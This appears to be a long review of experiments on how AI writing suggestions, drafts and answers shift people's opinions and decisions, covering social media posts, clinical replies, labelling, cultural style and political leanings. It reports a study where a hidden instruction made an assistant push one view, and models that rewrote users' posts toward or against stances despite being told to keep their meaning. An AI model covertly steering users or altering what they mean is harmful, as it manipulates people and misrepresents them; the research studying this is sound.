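Haste also can't directly explain the survey result, since clicking "yes" takes as long as clicking "no". But the comparison of quick and slow writers covers only their posts, so it doesn't show whether the slow writers' attitudes changed as much as the quick writers' did.

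The experiment also can't separate the effect of writing from the effect of reading. People with an assistant had one-sided arguments in front of them for almost two minutes, and nobody read the same arguments without writing, so a leaflet might have had the same effect. Waldron's phrase about "the process of writing" therefore goes further than the design supports, but the finding that people's reported views moved after they used the assistant doesn't depend on that claim.

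### No baseline

To avoid the pull of consistency, the researchers never asked participants for their overall opinion before the task.

With about 500 people per group, chance would rarely produce differences as large as those in the survey, but the answers don't show whose views changed. The share of people who gave a neutral answer was almost the same in all three groups, at between 30% and 33%, so the assistants did more than lead undecided people to take a side. Some people with the favourable assistant may have gone from "no" to neutral while others went from neutral to "yes". Writing the post may also have changed people's views even without an assistant. Posts in the control group usually opened with two favourable points and ended on a critical conclusion. If writing such a post made people more critical, part of the favourable assistant's effect was to prevent that change.

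Instead of measuring opinions beforehand, the researchers asked participants at the end of the study what they had thought before taking part. These answers also differed between the groups, by 14% of a standard deviation. People may have adjusted their memory of their earlier opinion to fit the new one. Or the groups may have differed slightly from the start, in which case the true shift in attitudes was smaller than the measured one. Jakesch and colleagues treat the gap as an effect of the assistants. Random assignment makes that explanation more likely, but only an earlier measurement could have settled the question.

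Their reason for leaving out the baseline now looks weaker. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, found that asking the same question before and after a treatment made estimates much more precise while adding little or no bias. A later paper, *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, objects that this conclusion rests on only six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly practised survey-takers. Prolific's members are similar, so the finding probably applies to a study like this one. Experiments published in 2026 did measure attitudes beforehand.

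### Guessing the purpose

Participants who guess what a researcher hopes to find may give answers that support it, a problem known as a demand effect. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they thought the study was about, most named opinions on social media or the use of writing assistants. About 14% mentioned that it might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

That percentage is low, but not low enough to dismiss the objection by itself. If "yes" counts as 1, neutral as 0 and "no" as −1, the control group averaged 0.02 and the group with the favourable assistant 0.20. If all of the 14% had answered "yes" to please the researchers, the average would have risen by about 0.14 points, or about three-quarters of the difference between the groups. But it would be odd for all of them to do so, and the evidence on demand effects suggests that few people do.

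Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published political science experiments with more than 12,000 online participants. They told some participants, chosen at random, what the experiments were testing, and in some versions stated the hypothesis outright. On average, telling them didn't change the results. Even when the researchers paid people to answer as expected, the results changed only in some cases. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the wider evidence and conclude that the potential impact of these effects is limited. Mummolo and Peterson's participants answered surveys and didn't write with an assistant, so the comparison isn't exact, but participants guessing the study's purpose is unlikely to explain most of the shift.

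### What the writers noticed

After the opinion survey, the researchers asked the roughly 1,000 participants who had used an assistant what they thought of it. They grouped the answers by whether the assistant's side matched the opinion each participant remembered having before the study.

| | Assistant supported their view | Their view was neutral | Assistant contradicted their view |
|---|---|---|---|
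| Sentences written without accepting a suggestion | 59% | 62% | 72% |
| Sentences accepted whole | 15% | 11% | 8% |
| Found the assistant knowledgeable | 84% | 69% | 66% |
| Found its suggestions balanced and reasonable | 80% | 64% | 52% |
| Did not find them balanced and reasonable | 10% | 16% | 30% |
| Said it inspired or changed their argument | 34% | 23% | 20% |

People accepted less of the suggested text when the assistant contradicted their view, so they weren't accepting it blindly. About half of them still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only 30% disagreed. Among people whose view the assistant supported, 10% disagreed, as readers are less likely to notice that a text is one-sided when they already agree with it.

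The question about balance is flawed because it asks about two qualities at once. Participants might well have noticed that every suggestion praised social media and still found each one reasonable. They had no good answer to give, and some probably agreed. More people may therefore have noticed the slant than the 10% to 30% who objected to it.

The table's columns aren't entirely reliable either, because they depend on people's memory of their earlier opinion. If the assistant had changed someone's mind, and they now believed they had always held the new view, they would count as a person whose view it supported.

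Still, few people said that the assistant had affected their argument, and denials were most common among those whose side differed from the assistant's (59%). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, offered an explanation in Waldron's article: "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded." People finishing their own paragraph have less reason to be on guard than people reading an advertisement, who know that another party wants something from them.

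### Latent persuasion and the default option

Jakesch and colleagues call this kind of influence latent persuasion. A language model produces some views more often than others, and so shifts opinions by "making it easy to express certain views but not others". In ordinary persuasion, as they describe it, someone instead composes a message and delivers it to an audience. Latent persuasion can happen without anyone intending it, and the views a model favors may vary with the user, the product and the context. The people it influences then pass the influence on to those who read what they write.

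The researchers present the idea as an extension of what economists and psychologists know about defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing. For example, if a form asks people to tick a box only if they don't want to be organ donors, donation is the default. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of data covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by d = 0.68, or about 27 percentage points in yes-or-no choices. The results varied widely, and in two cases making an option the default lowered its uptake.

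Jachimowicz and colleagues distinguish three ways a default can work: it may save effort, look like a recommendation, or seem to be the existing state of affairs, which people are reluctant to give up. The first two apply easily to inline completions. Pressing a key is less work than composing a sentence, and most participants credited the assistant with expertise. The third fits less well, since the grey text isn't part of the post until the writer accepts it. Some writers still see it that way. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed said, "For me, suggestions are more like a default."

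Strictly speaking, a completion isn't a default, because the writer has to accept it before it enters the text. In this respect it is a weaker influence than a pre-ticked box, which makes people donors if they ignore it.

In other respects, a suggested completion may be stronger than a ticked box on a form, or at least harder to resist. The form shows both options and which one is ticked, but a writer who is shown a completion doesn't see what else the model could have suggested. An official can tell which way a form leans by reading it, whereas a language model's lean appears only across many suggestions, and its developers may not know of it. Unlike a ticked box, a completion also contains reasons, which could explain how it affects what people think as well as what they choose.

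The sizes of these effects are hard to compare with those of defaults. Studies of defaults usually test one default against its opposite, so the nearest equivalent here is the gap between the favourable and the critical assistant. The reported effects add up to a gap of about 1 SD for the posts and 0.4 SD for attitudes, compared with 0.68 for defaults. But the studies of defaults measured choices, such as whether to join a savings plan, which this experiment did not.

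*The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments and a meta-analysis in which the advantage of a default grew when people had little time to decide and was trivial or absent when they had longer. The lean in the posts also shrank among slower writers, but it remained substantial. If completions worked only by saving effort, it should have shrunk further. The comparison is loose because the writers set their own pace, but it suggests that those who took their time were also responding to the arguments in the suggestions.

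The 2023 paper discusses whether people learned something new from the suggestions, deferred to the assistant or changed their minds because of what they found themselves writing. It doesn't establish which of these explanations is right, and researchers examined them more closely in 2026.

### One topic, a strong lean and a single session

Jakesch and colleagues state that they tested only one topic, on which opinions were mixed. People who already hold firm views on abortion or immigration might not change them at all. Waldron reports that the team repeated the experiment with a different topic and again found that the assistants swayed people, but that result isn't in the paper. Larger experiments in 2026 covered more topics.

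The researchers also made the lean much stronger than an ordinary product's would be, because they wanted to know what such assistants could do, including in the hands of someone who meant to misuse them. They chose the message, and a short hidden instruction was enough to deliver it. This makes the experiment a better guide to deliberate manipulation than to the accidental leans that the term "latent persuasion" was coined to include. The experiment doesn't show whether a model that leans one way in 55% of its suggestions, rather than 86%, would have any measurable effect on attitudes.

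The researchers argue that their design could also understate the influence of assistants with a weaker leaning. Participants used the assistant once, for a few minutes, whereas millions of people would use one every day if it were built into their e-mail program. Small shifts might then add up, but they might also wear off between messages, or people might learn to discount the suggestions. An experiment with one session can't show which would happen.

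The experiment also didn't measure how long the shift lasted, because participants took the survey in the same session. When discussing the study's ethics, the researchers describe the change as probably temporary and no greater than what people ordinarily experience from advertising, but they had no later measurement to support this. In May 2023, according to Waldron, the team was still investigating how long the effects last.

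The researchers invited back everyone from the experiment and its pilot studies, and 1,469 people accepted. They read an explanation of the design and results, and received a link to a nonpartisan summary of the arguments about social media. Any later survey of these people would have measured the effect of that explanation as well as any lasting effect of the experiment.

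## When a suggestion becomes a decision, 2023 to 2026

The social media experiment measured what people wrote and said they believed, but its participants had nothing to decide. In other studies, people judged whether a patient should come in, how suspicious a mammogram looked, or whether a number copied from a table was right. Most of these studies used simulated cases, but they come closer to showing whether a ready-made answer changes a decision.

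Suppose a doctor would have asked a patient to come in today, but sends an AI draft that tells her to wait until Monday. The patient could get this same message for several reasons. The draft may have contained better information, such as a common side effect that the doctor had forgotten. The doctor may still have preferred today but not wanted to rewrite the message. Or the draft may have anchored the doctor's judgement, which means that he started from its answer and adjusted it too little.

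Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If they put errors into the advice, people who follow it aren't benefiting from better information, although they may have had good reason to trust the source. If they make a suggestion more work to reject without changing its content, any change in the answers comes from the added effort. To test for anchoring, they can show the suggestion to some people before they judge the case and to others only afterwards. Both groups end up with the same information, so if the first group's final answers are closer to the suggestion, the order caused the difference. This test isn't perfect, because people who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

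### Doctors answering patients from AI drafts

Drafting replies to patients' online portal messages was one of the first uses of language models in medical records software. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, simulated this use at a Boston hospital in 2023. GPT-4 wrote 100 questions from imaginary cancer patients, each with a medical background, and an oncologist edited them for realism. Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 questions as they normally would. They then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them acceptable to send.

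The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited versions 160. Physicians who had written none of the replies sorted their contents into ten categories, such as telling the patient to come in or explaining how to manage a symptom at home. By this measure, the edited replies did not differ significantly from the drafts but differed clearly from the doctors' own replies. Compared with the doctors' own replies, the drafts less often included instructions to come in, urgently or otherwise, or details of what the doctor would do next. They more often included general education, advice on self-care and a plan in case things changed.

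Doctors who answered the same question also agreed with each other more when they worked from a draft. Their agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen, Guevara and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own.

The difference in length could make the edited replies more alike without any doctor having changed her mind. A doctor who writes 34 words leaves out a lot that she would agree with, and two doctors' replies will agree more if both keep a paragraph about nausea. If doctors left out instructions to come in when they edited drafts, that would be better evidence of a changed decision. The edited replies resemble the drafts, which suggests that this sometimes happened, but comparing totals doesn't show how often the advice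 to a particular patient changed. Every doctor also wrote replies first and edited drafts second, so practice or fatigue may account for part of the difference.

In 77% of their assessments, the doctors said the draft made them more efficient. They judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments, and of death in one. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the case was. If a doctor tends to keep the draft's assessment, this kind of error matters most.

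Doctors in real clinics seem to use the drafts more sparingly. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies in primary care. Doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. In the study's examples, doctors kept a draft's pleasantries but changed its substance. Some found the drafts too focused on visits, which is roughly the opposite of the lean in the Boston simulation. A lean in one hospital's drafts may therefore not appear in another's if the model or its instructions differ.

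*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. It reports that few doctors in real-world pilots used the drafts, and those who did nearly always edited them. A draft can still influence a doctor who edits it, as happened with the oncologists in Boston, but the drafts can't affect many patients if doctors rarely use them.

The evidence on whether AI drafts save clinicians time is mixed. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that New York University researchers found clinicians replied about 20 seconds faster when they used a draft, though reviewing and editing might cancel out the gain. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers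 compared AI replies with real ones and concluded that correcting a draft may take longer than writing a reply.

Newer models may change that balance. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing where each reply came from. Drafts from the records company Epic averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while drafts from systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the newer drafts to need less editing, but the researchers did not time any editing. Better drafts give doctors less to correct but may also give them less reason to check, so the few remaining errors could be more likely to reach patients.

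### When the advice is wrong

The Boston simulation can't distinguish the effect of better information from anchoring, because nobody knew which reply would have been best for an imaginary patient. Studies of diagnosis can test this more clearly, because researchers can choose cases with known answers and deliberately insert errors.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment of this kind by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category for how suspicious it looked. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

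| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Better information can't explain the results in the right-hand column. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The table somewhat exaggerates the harm of wrong suggestions. Both columns come from readings with a suggestion, so part of the gap between them is the benefit of a correct one. Measuring the harm alone would require a comparison with unaided readings.

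The experiment also doesn't separate anchoring from saving effort. Choosing a different category takes no longer than choosing the suggested one, but looking closely enough to notice that the suggestion is wrong takes work. The radiologists had also seen ten correct suggestions in a row, so trusting the eleventh was reasonable. They would probably have relied on the product less if they had known that it would be wrong in 30% of the remaining cases.

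Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that tested whether such doctors still follow bad advice when they are free to ignore it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations. The doctors worked through six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the suggestions for three cases contained deliberate errors. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, this group's diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% in the group that got error-free suggestions.

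Both groups had ChatGPT's advice, so this gap is the effect of the errors in that advice, not of "AI exposure", as the newsletter says. The gap is an average over six cases, and the advice differed between the groups in only three of them. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points on the cases that contained them.

Accurate advice has benefits of a similar size. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals. Wrong AI advice made their decisions less accurate than no advice did, while correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. That can be literally true only if fewer than one in ten decisions were accurate without advice. The figure is more likely an odds ratio, which, as in the social media experiment, sounds larger than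 the change in percentages.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, varied the order in which 70 clinicians and an AI system gave their opinions. In one version, the clinician saw the AI's diagnosis first. In the other, the clinician made an assessment before the AI gave a second opinion. Both versions included an AI-written synthesis of the two assessments. Clinicians were 85% accurate when the AI went first and 82% accurate when it went second, compared with 75% for clinicians who used only conventional resources.

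The information was much the same in both orders, so strong anchoring should have produced a larger difference in accuracy between them. But accuracy measures anchoring only indirectly. If the AI is usually right, a clinician who sticks to its answer scores well overall, and the harm from anchoring appears only in the cases where the AI is wrong.

One trial looked for changed decisions in working clinics and found none. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compares doctors' notes on patients who had used a chatbot before the consultation with notes on patients who had not. A classifier told the two sets apart barely better than chance. The researchers also found no significant differences in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, tests ordered or treatment plans. Notes record only part of a decision, so similar notes don't prove that nothing changed.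 Still, a doctor in a consultation can question and examine the patient, which gives her much more evidence of her own to weigh against the chatbot's than a doctor answering a portal message has.

### Checking labels that a model proposes

Researchers and AI developers often pay people to label data, for instance by marking which topics a text mentions. To save money, some have a language model propose labels for people to check. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how this affects the labels.

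Researchers recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic, with 20 possible labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people judged each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. The control group saw only the excerpt. Other groups also saw GPT-4's proposed labels as a line of text, as a line of text that said they came from AI, or as options already highlighted on the screen.

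In the control group, which saw no suggestions, majority decisions included 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have proposed. With suggestions, they included between 81% and 87%. All five people agreed on only 8% of GPT-4's labels in the control group, compared with 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

The suggestions also changed which personal motives for vaccination looked common. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest motive in the control group's labels, where it appeared four times. With suggested labels, it appeared 19 times and tied for second most common. A health department that read the assisted labels could form a different idea of what persuades people.

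Models also appear more accurate when researchers grade them against labels that the models' own suggestions have influenced. Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against labels from people who worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen the model's suggestions.

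Haste doesn't seem to be the reason. People with GPT-4's suggestions spent between 66 and 79 seconds on each excerpt, versus 54 in the control group, although some of that time went on an extra question about the suggestions' quality. They failed simple test questions no more often than the control group, and they felt more confident. But the experiment can't rule out that the suggestions gave people better information. These labels have no agreed correct answers, and someone who had overlooked a theme might be right to add it after seeing it suggested.

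*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of effort by varying how much work it took to reject a suggestion. The researchers prepared a set of greenhouse gas emissions figures, knowing which were wrong, and asked 2,784 people to check them. They presented the figures as ones an AI had taken from tables in company reports. Everyone could mark a figure as incorrect, but a randomly chosen half also had to find and type the right one when they did.

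People who had to type a correction marked fewer figures as wrong than the other group and let more errors pass. Everyone saw the same suggestions, so the extra work must have caused the difference. The effect was small and did not make them less accurate overall. They also rejected fewer correct figures, and they handled 68% of the figures correctly, against 66% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants, there was no significant difference in accuracy. Making a suggestion harder to reject therefore discourages both good and bad corrections, and which effect matters more depends on how often the suggestions are wrong.

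Beck and colleagues also tested first impressions by making the first three figures all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This didn't meaningfully change how people treated the next seven. A bonus for the most accurate 10% didn't help, perhaps because many errors were too hard to spot. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for counting emissions.

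People with less favourable views of AI were more accurate, mainly because they let fewer errors pass. A survey measured these views a week earlier, and they weren't randomly assigned, so sceptics may have differed in other ways. Every participant saw suggested figures, so the experiment shows how people check an AI's work but not whether they would have done better alone.

### Judgements made before the advice appears

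In all of these studies, the suggestion was on the screen when people decided. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether the influence carries over to judgements people make without seeing a suggestion.

The researchers first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set was, on average, more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image-recognition program on those answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad. When people's answers are inconsistent, a program can improve its predictions by favouring the more common answer, which turns a small bias into a larger one.

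Another 50 people judged 150 sets alone and then 300 more with the program. For each of the 300, they gave their own answer, saw the program's, and could then change theirs. They changed their answer in 32.7% of the trials where the program disagreed with them and 0.3% of those where it agreed. In a separate experiment, people who saw no second answer changed theirs in about 4% of trials.

The program's accuracy gave participants little reason to switch to its answers so often. It was right about 66% of the time, compared with 63% for the people whose answers it had learned from. If the new participants were as accurate as those people and their mistakes were unrelated to the program's, the program would be right in only about 53% of disagreements. But participants didn't know this, and many probably assumed that a program trained for the task would be better at it than they were.

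Glickman and Sharot tested the effect of such assumptions by changing the source of the second answer and what they told participants about it. The table gives the share of disagreements in which people switched.

| | Participants thought it came from a person | Participants thought it came from AI |
|---|---|---|
| It came from a person | 11% | 32% |
| It came from the program | 17% | 33% |

The label mattered more than the source. People were almost three times as likely to change their minds in response to another person's answer if they believed it came from AI. Pure anchoring on the answer shouldn't depend on its label, so trust explains much of this effect.

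To see whether the bias carried over, the researchers looked at the answers people gave before seeing the program's. Participants called 49.9% of the sets sad in the blocks without the program, 50.7% in the first block with it and 61.4% in the last. Since they hadn't yet seen the program's answer, they couldn't have been copying it or accepting it to save effort. They had learned to judge faces as the program did. Participants' answers didn't drift this way when they had a human partner instead of the program.

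This shows that the influence outlasted each piece of advice. The study could not show whether it also outlasted the session, because participants did not judge any faces after the program was gone. Glickman and Sharot say that how long the bias lasts has yet to be tested.

Another of their experiments did test participants afterwards, but only immediately. Participants chose which of six people, who differed in race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. After they saw pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men, the share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%.

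People learn from accurate programs in the same way. In a task estimating the percentage of dots moving to the right, participants' average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points when they worked with an accurate program. With a program that overestimated by about 25 points, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In both cases, participants gave these answers before seeing the program's. They thought the accurate program had influenced them more, but the researchers measured equal influence from both.

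Suggestions can also counteract an existing bias. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, ran four experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at photographs of strangers and chose traits that fitted their first impression, on their own and then with recommendations they believed came from an AI. When the recommended traits matched gender stereotypes, people's choices became more stereotyped. When the recommendations went against the stereotypes, the bias disappeared and even reversed, although these recommendations had less influence than the stereotypical ones. A photograph doesn't reveal whether someone is warm or assertive, so the recommendations can't have worked by being more accurate. They may have changed only which traits people clicked on, not what they thought of the person.

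### Direct answers in search results

Search engines also offer ready-made answers in boxes above the results. *The Answer Bot Effect* (Epstein, 2022) reports experiments in which 1,736 people received basic facts about two candidates and then answers that favoured one of them. Biased answer boxes shifted voting preferences by as much as 38.6%. A single exchange with a digital assistant shifted them by more than 40%, and several answers biased in the same direction shifted them by more than 65%. When the researchers disguised the bias, the shifts were still large and almost nobody noticed the bias.

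These figures are far larger than the shifts in attitude after writing about social media, and the experiments' design helps explain why. Participants knew little about the candidates beyond what the researchers had told them, so a biased answer made up much of their information. Voters in a real election have other sources and often a party they already support. The experiments also measured stated preferences, not votes. Reduced searching probably contributed too. When shown answer boxes, people spent less time searching and clicked on fewer results, so they had fewer chances to find a different view.

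An answer box gives the user a ready-made answer, while a search suggestion completes a query as the user types. A suggested query could affect a decision by changing what people look up, but they would still have to read the results. Epstein's experiments tested ready-made answers, so they don't show how large that effect would be.

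## Whose values the suggestions carry, 2023 to 2026

Jakesch and colleagues instructed the model in their social media experiment to favour one side. Most people write with assistants that have no such instruction, but these can still favour some responses, as Smart Reply did with friendly answers. Bhat and colleagues point out that any assistant has to offer some framings and arguments rather than others, even if its makers intend it to be neutral. Researchers have looked for cultural and political leanings by giving the same assistant to people in different countries, and by having models write or edit thousands of texts on disputed questions.

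### One assistant in two countries

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in their own country all their lives. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about their favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an e-mail asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 65 of the 118 participants to receive inline completions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The others wrote without suggestions.

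The model's instructions named the topic but no culture. In a trial, the researchers added "Give American suggestions", but with or without that line, the model offered Western suggestions until the writer's own text mentioned something Indian. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. None of the Indian participants ended up writing about the first celebrity it suggested.

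The experiment doesn't show whether these suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three Indian participants with the assistant named sushi as their favourite food, and none did without it. But almost the same share wrote about Christmas with the assistant (5 of 36) as without it (3 of 24). Indian public figures appeared in 16 of 36 essays with the assistant and 13 of 24 without it. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance in such small groups.

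The evidence on wording is stronger. The researchers turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the Indian and American texts on each topic were. Average similarity rose from 0.48 without the assistant to 0.54 with it, where 1 is the maximum. A program trained to identify a writer's country from the embeddings also became less accurate, falling from 90.6% to 83.5%. On the leave e-mails, which don't call for any food or festival, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, where always answering "Indian" would have scored 55%. Corrected grammar doesn't explain this, because an automatic check found that errors fell by similar amounts in both countries.

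Some convergence was inevitable, since the same model supplied about half of the text in the Indian essays and 42% in the American ones. To measure how far each group had moved towards the other, the researchers compared assisted writers from one country with unaided writers from the other. The assistant brought Indians closer to the Americans' unaided style by d = 0.22, and Americans closer to the Indians' by d = 0.12. That supports the paper's claim of a Western lean, but the difference is small, and part of it may reflect the larger share of AI text in the Indian essays. The statistical tests also treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent observations, although the essays come from only 118 people, so the results look more certain than they are.

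Readers of the assisted essays might lose cultural detail. One participant who wrote about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, without the assistant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who wrote with the assistant, described "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which would fit Christmas equally well. An unaided essay on biryani, a rice dish, mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg and lemon pickle, while an assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices".

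Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that the Americans benefited more from the assistant, because the Indians accepted more of the suggestions (25% against 19%) and edited accepted suggestions in slightly more of their texts without saving significantly more time. The Indians' average time per text fell by 35%, from 278 to 180 seconds, and the Americans' by 30%, from 232 to 161.

The researchers therefore divided each writer's speed by the number of suggestions accepted, and found that Indians got less out of each one. But if two people write equally fast, and one accepts four suggestions and the other five, the second person scores lower on this measure even if every suggestion helped both of them equally. The safer conclusion is that the Indians used more suggestions to save a similar amount of time.

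### Drafts in an unfamiliar style

A whole draft can override a writer's style more completely. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Sakai, Shoda and colleagues had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three e-mails to a boss in their own language, for example to decline a task. They wrote the first one alone. For the other two they could edit AI drafts, one direct and one indirect and apologetic. The researchers counted apologies, softened requests and other signs of indirectness and politeness per 100 words.

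| | Average change with the direct draft | Average change with the apologetic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese writers | 3.70 | 0.23 |
| American writers | 0.53 | 4.90 |

Both groups' writing changed most when the draft's style differed from their own, largely because people edited so little. Around nine-tenths of the words in the finished e-mails came from the drafts, so the e-mails kept the drafts' style, and the people who had started furthest from that style moved furthest. The table therefore shows that people rarely restored their own style, but not that an unfamiliar style is especially influential.

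Sakai and colleagues picked the drafts that differed most in style, so these figures don't describe an ordinary assistant. In their preparatory tests, which better reflect the models' defaults, GPT-5.5 produced the most direct drafts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were more indirect. All three became much more indirect when prompted in Japanese. The language of a prompt may therefore serve as a cue to the writer's culture, one that was missing when Agarwal and colleagues' Indian participants wrote in English.

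### Drafts on political issues

Measuring political leanings requires more texts than volunteers can write, so researchers usually test the models directly. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) collected requests for writing help that real users had sent to chatbots and turned them into 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about". They combined these with 212 political issues, each in neutral, positive and negative versions ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"). In November 2024 they gave a sample of 636,000 of these prompts to eight models. A classifier sorted the models' texts into five classes, from entirely favourable to entirely critical.

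The researchers counted a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts on the neutral version fell into the same class. GPT-4o-mini had a default stance on 180 of the 212 issues, and every model had one on more than 70%. Many of these defaults are unobjectionable. For 69 of GPT-4o-mini's 180 issues, the default was a neutral or balanced text, and some of the rest were matters like domestic violence, which few people would want a model to defend. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote very consistently and favourably about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, on which Americans disagree.

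The impact of social media on society, the subject of the 2023 experiment, was one of the issues on which the model was most neutral. Without a hidden instruction, an assistant built on this model would probably have shown little bias on that question.

To see whether the defaults favoured a party, Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American voters on 20 issues. They scored each issue from −1 to 1 by taking the share of texts or voters in favour minus the share against. On legalising same-sex marriage, the models scored between 0.91 and 0.95, Democrats 0.96 and Republicans −0.24. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. On some issues, such as the death penalty, they went further than either party. Democrats were almost evenly split on it (−0.04), while the models scored around −0.5. The voters were volunteers on a website, and 20 issues may not represent American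 politics as a whole.

Models from different companies gave very similar results, so switching products would have changed little. The clearest exceptions were about China. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often wrote neutrally about the country's internet restrictions and favourably about its political system, while the other models were more critical.

When prompted to take a particular side, the models usually did. GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote favourably on 79% of issues when asked to, and critically on 93%. But on more than a third of the issues, it also tended to mention points for the other side without being asked.

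### Edits to a view the writer already has

Someone who asks an assistant to polish a post has already written down their view, so any change to it is easier to identify than when a user asks for a blog post on an issue, perhaps without having formed a view. LinkedIn offered a post-polishing tool for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on similar tasks across 13 disputed topics. The models either improved real Twitter posts, in response to requests such as "Make the following post more engaging", or turned single-sentence arguments into posts. The instructions always required them to keep the user's voice and meaning.

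A set of classifiers scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The researchers then calculated:

lean = opinion after editing − opinion before editing

One sarcastic post, for instance, complained that wanting a better world "makes me ugly" and ended with the hashtag #feminist. It scored 0.704. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B changed it to "I'm proud to stand up for a world where everyone can thrive" and included a line about being "unapologetically beautiful". The new version scored 0.965, so the lean is 0.965 − 0.704 = 0.261 in favour of feminism.

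The researchers drew equal numbers of posts from both sides, as far as the data allowed, because a single post can't reveal a systematic lean. The model might make every post more emphatic, whichever side it takes. If a model moves a favourable post from 0.70 to 0.80 and a critical one from 0.30 to 0.20, both become more emphatic but the average shift is zero. If the critical post instead moves from 0.30 to 0.36, the average shift is 0.08 in favour.

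Google's Gemma 3 12B, which the paper describes in most detail, moved posts in favour of abortion, feminism, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. Most other models showed a similar pattern. These results leave out edits that the classifiers labelled as taking the opposite side from the original, because the researchers assumed users wouldn't send them. The researchers counted those edits separately, and the table shows how often they occurred with Gemma and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the test. The figures for gun control and the death penalty come from the task that began with an argument.

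| Topic | Gemma: from for to against | Gemma: from against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: from for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: from against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0% | 61% | 1% | 19% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6% | 57% | 1% | 15% |
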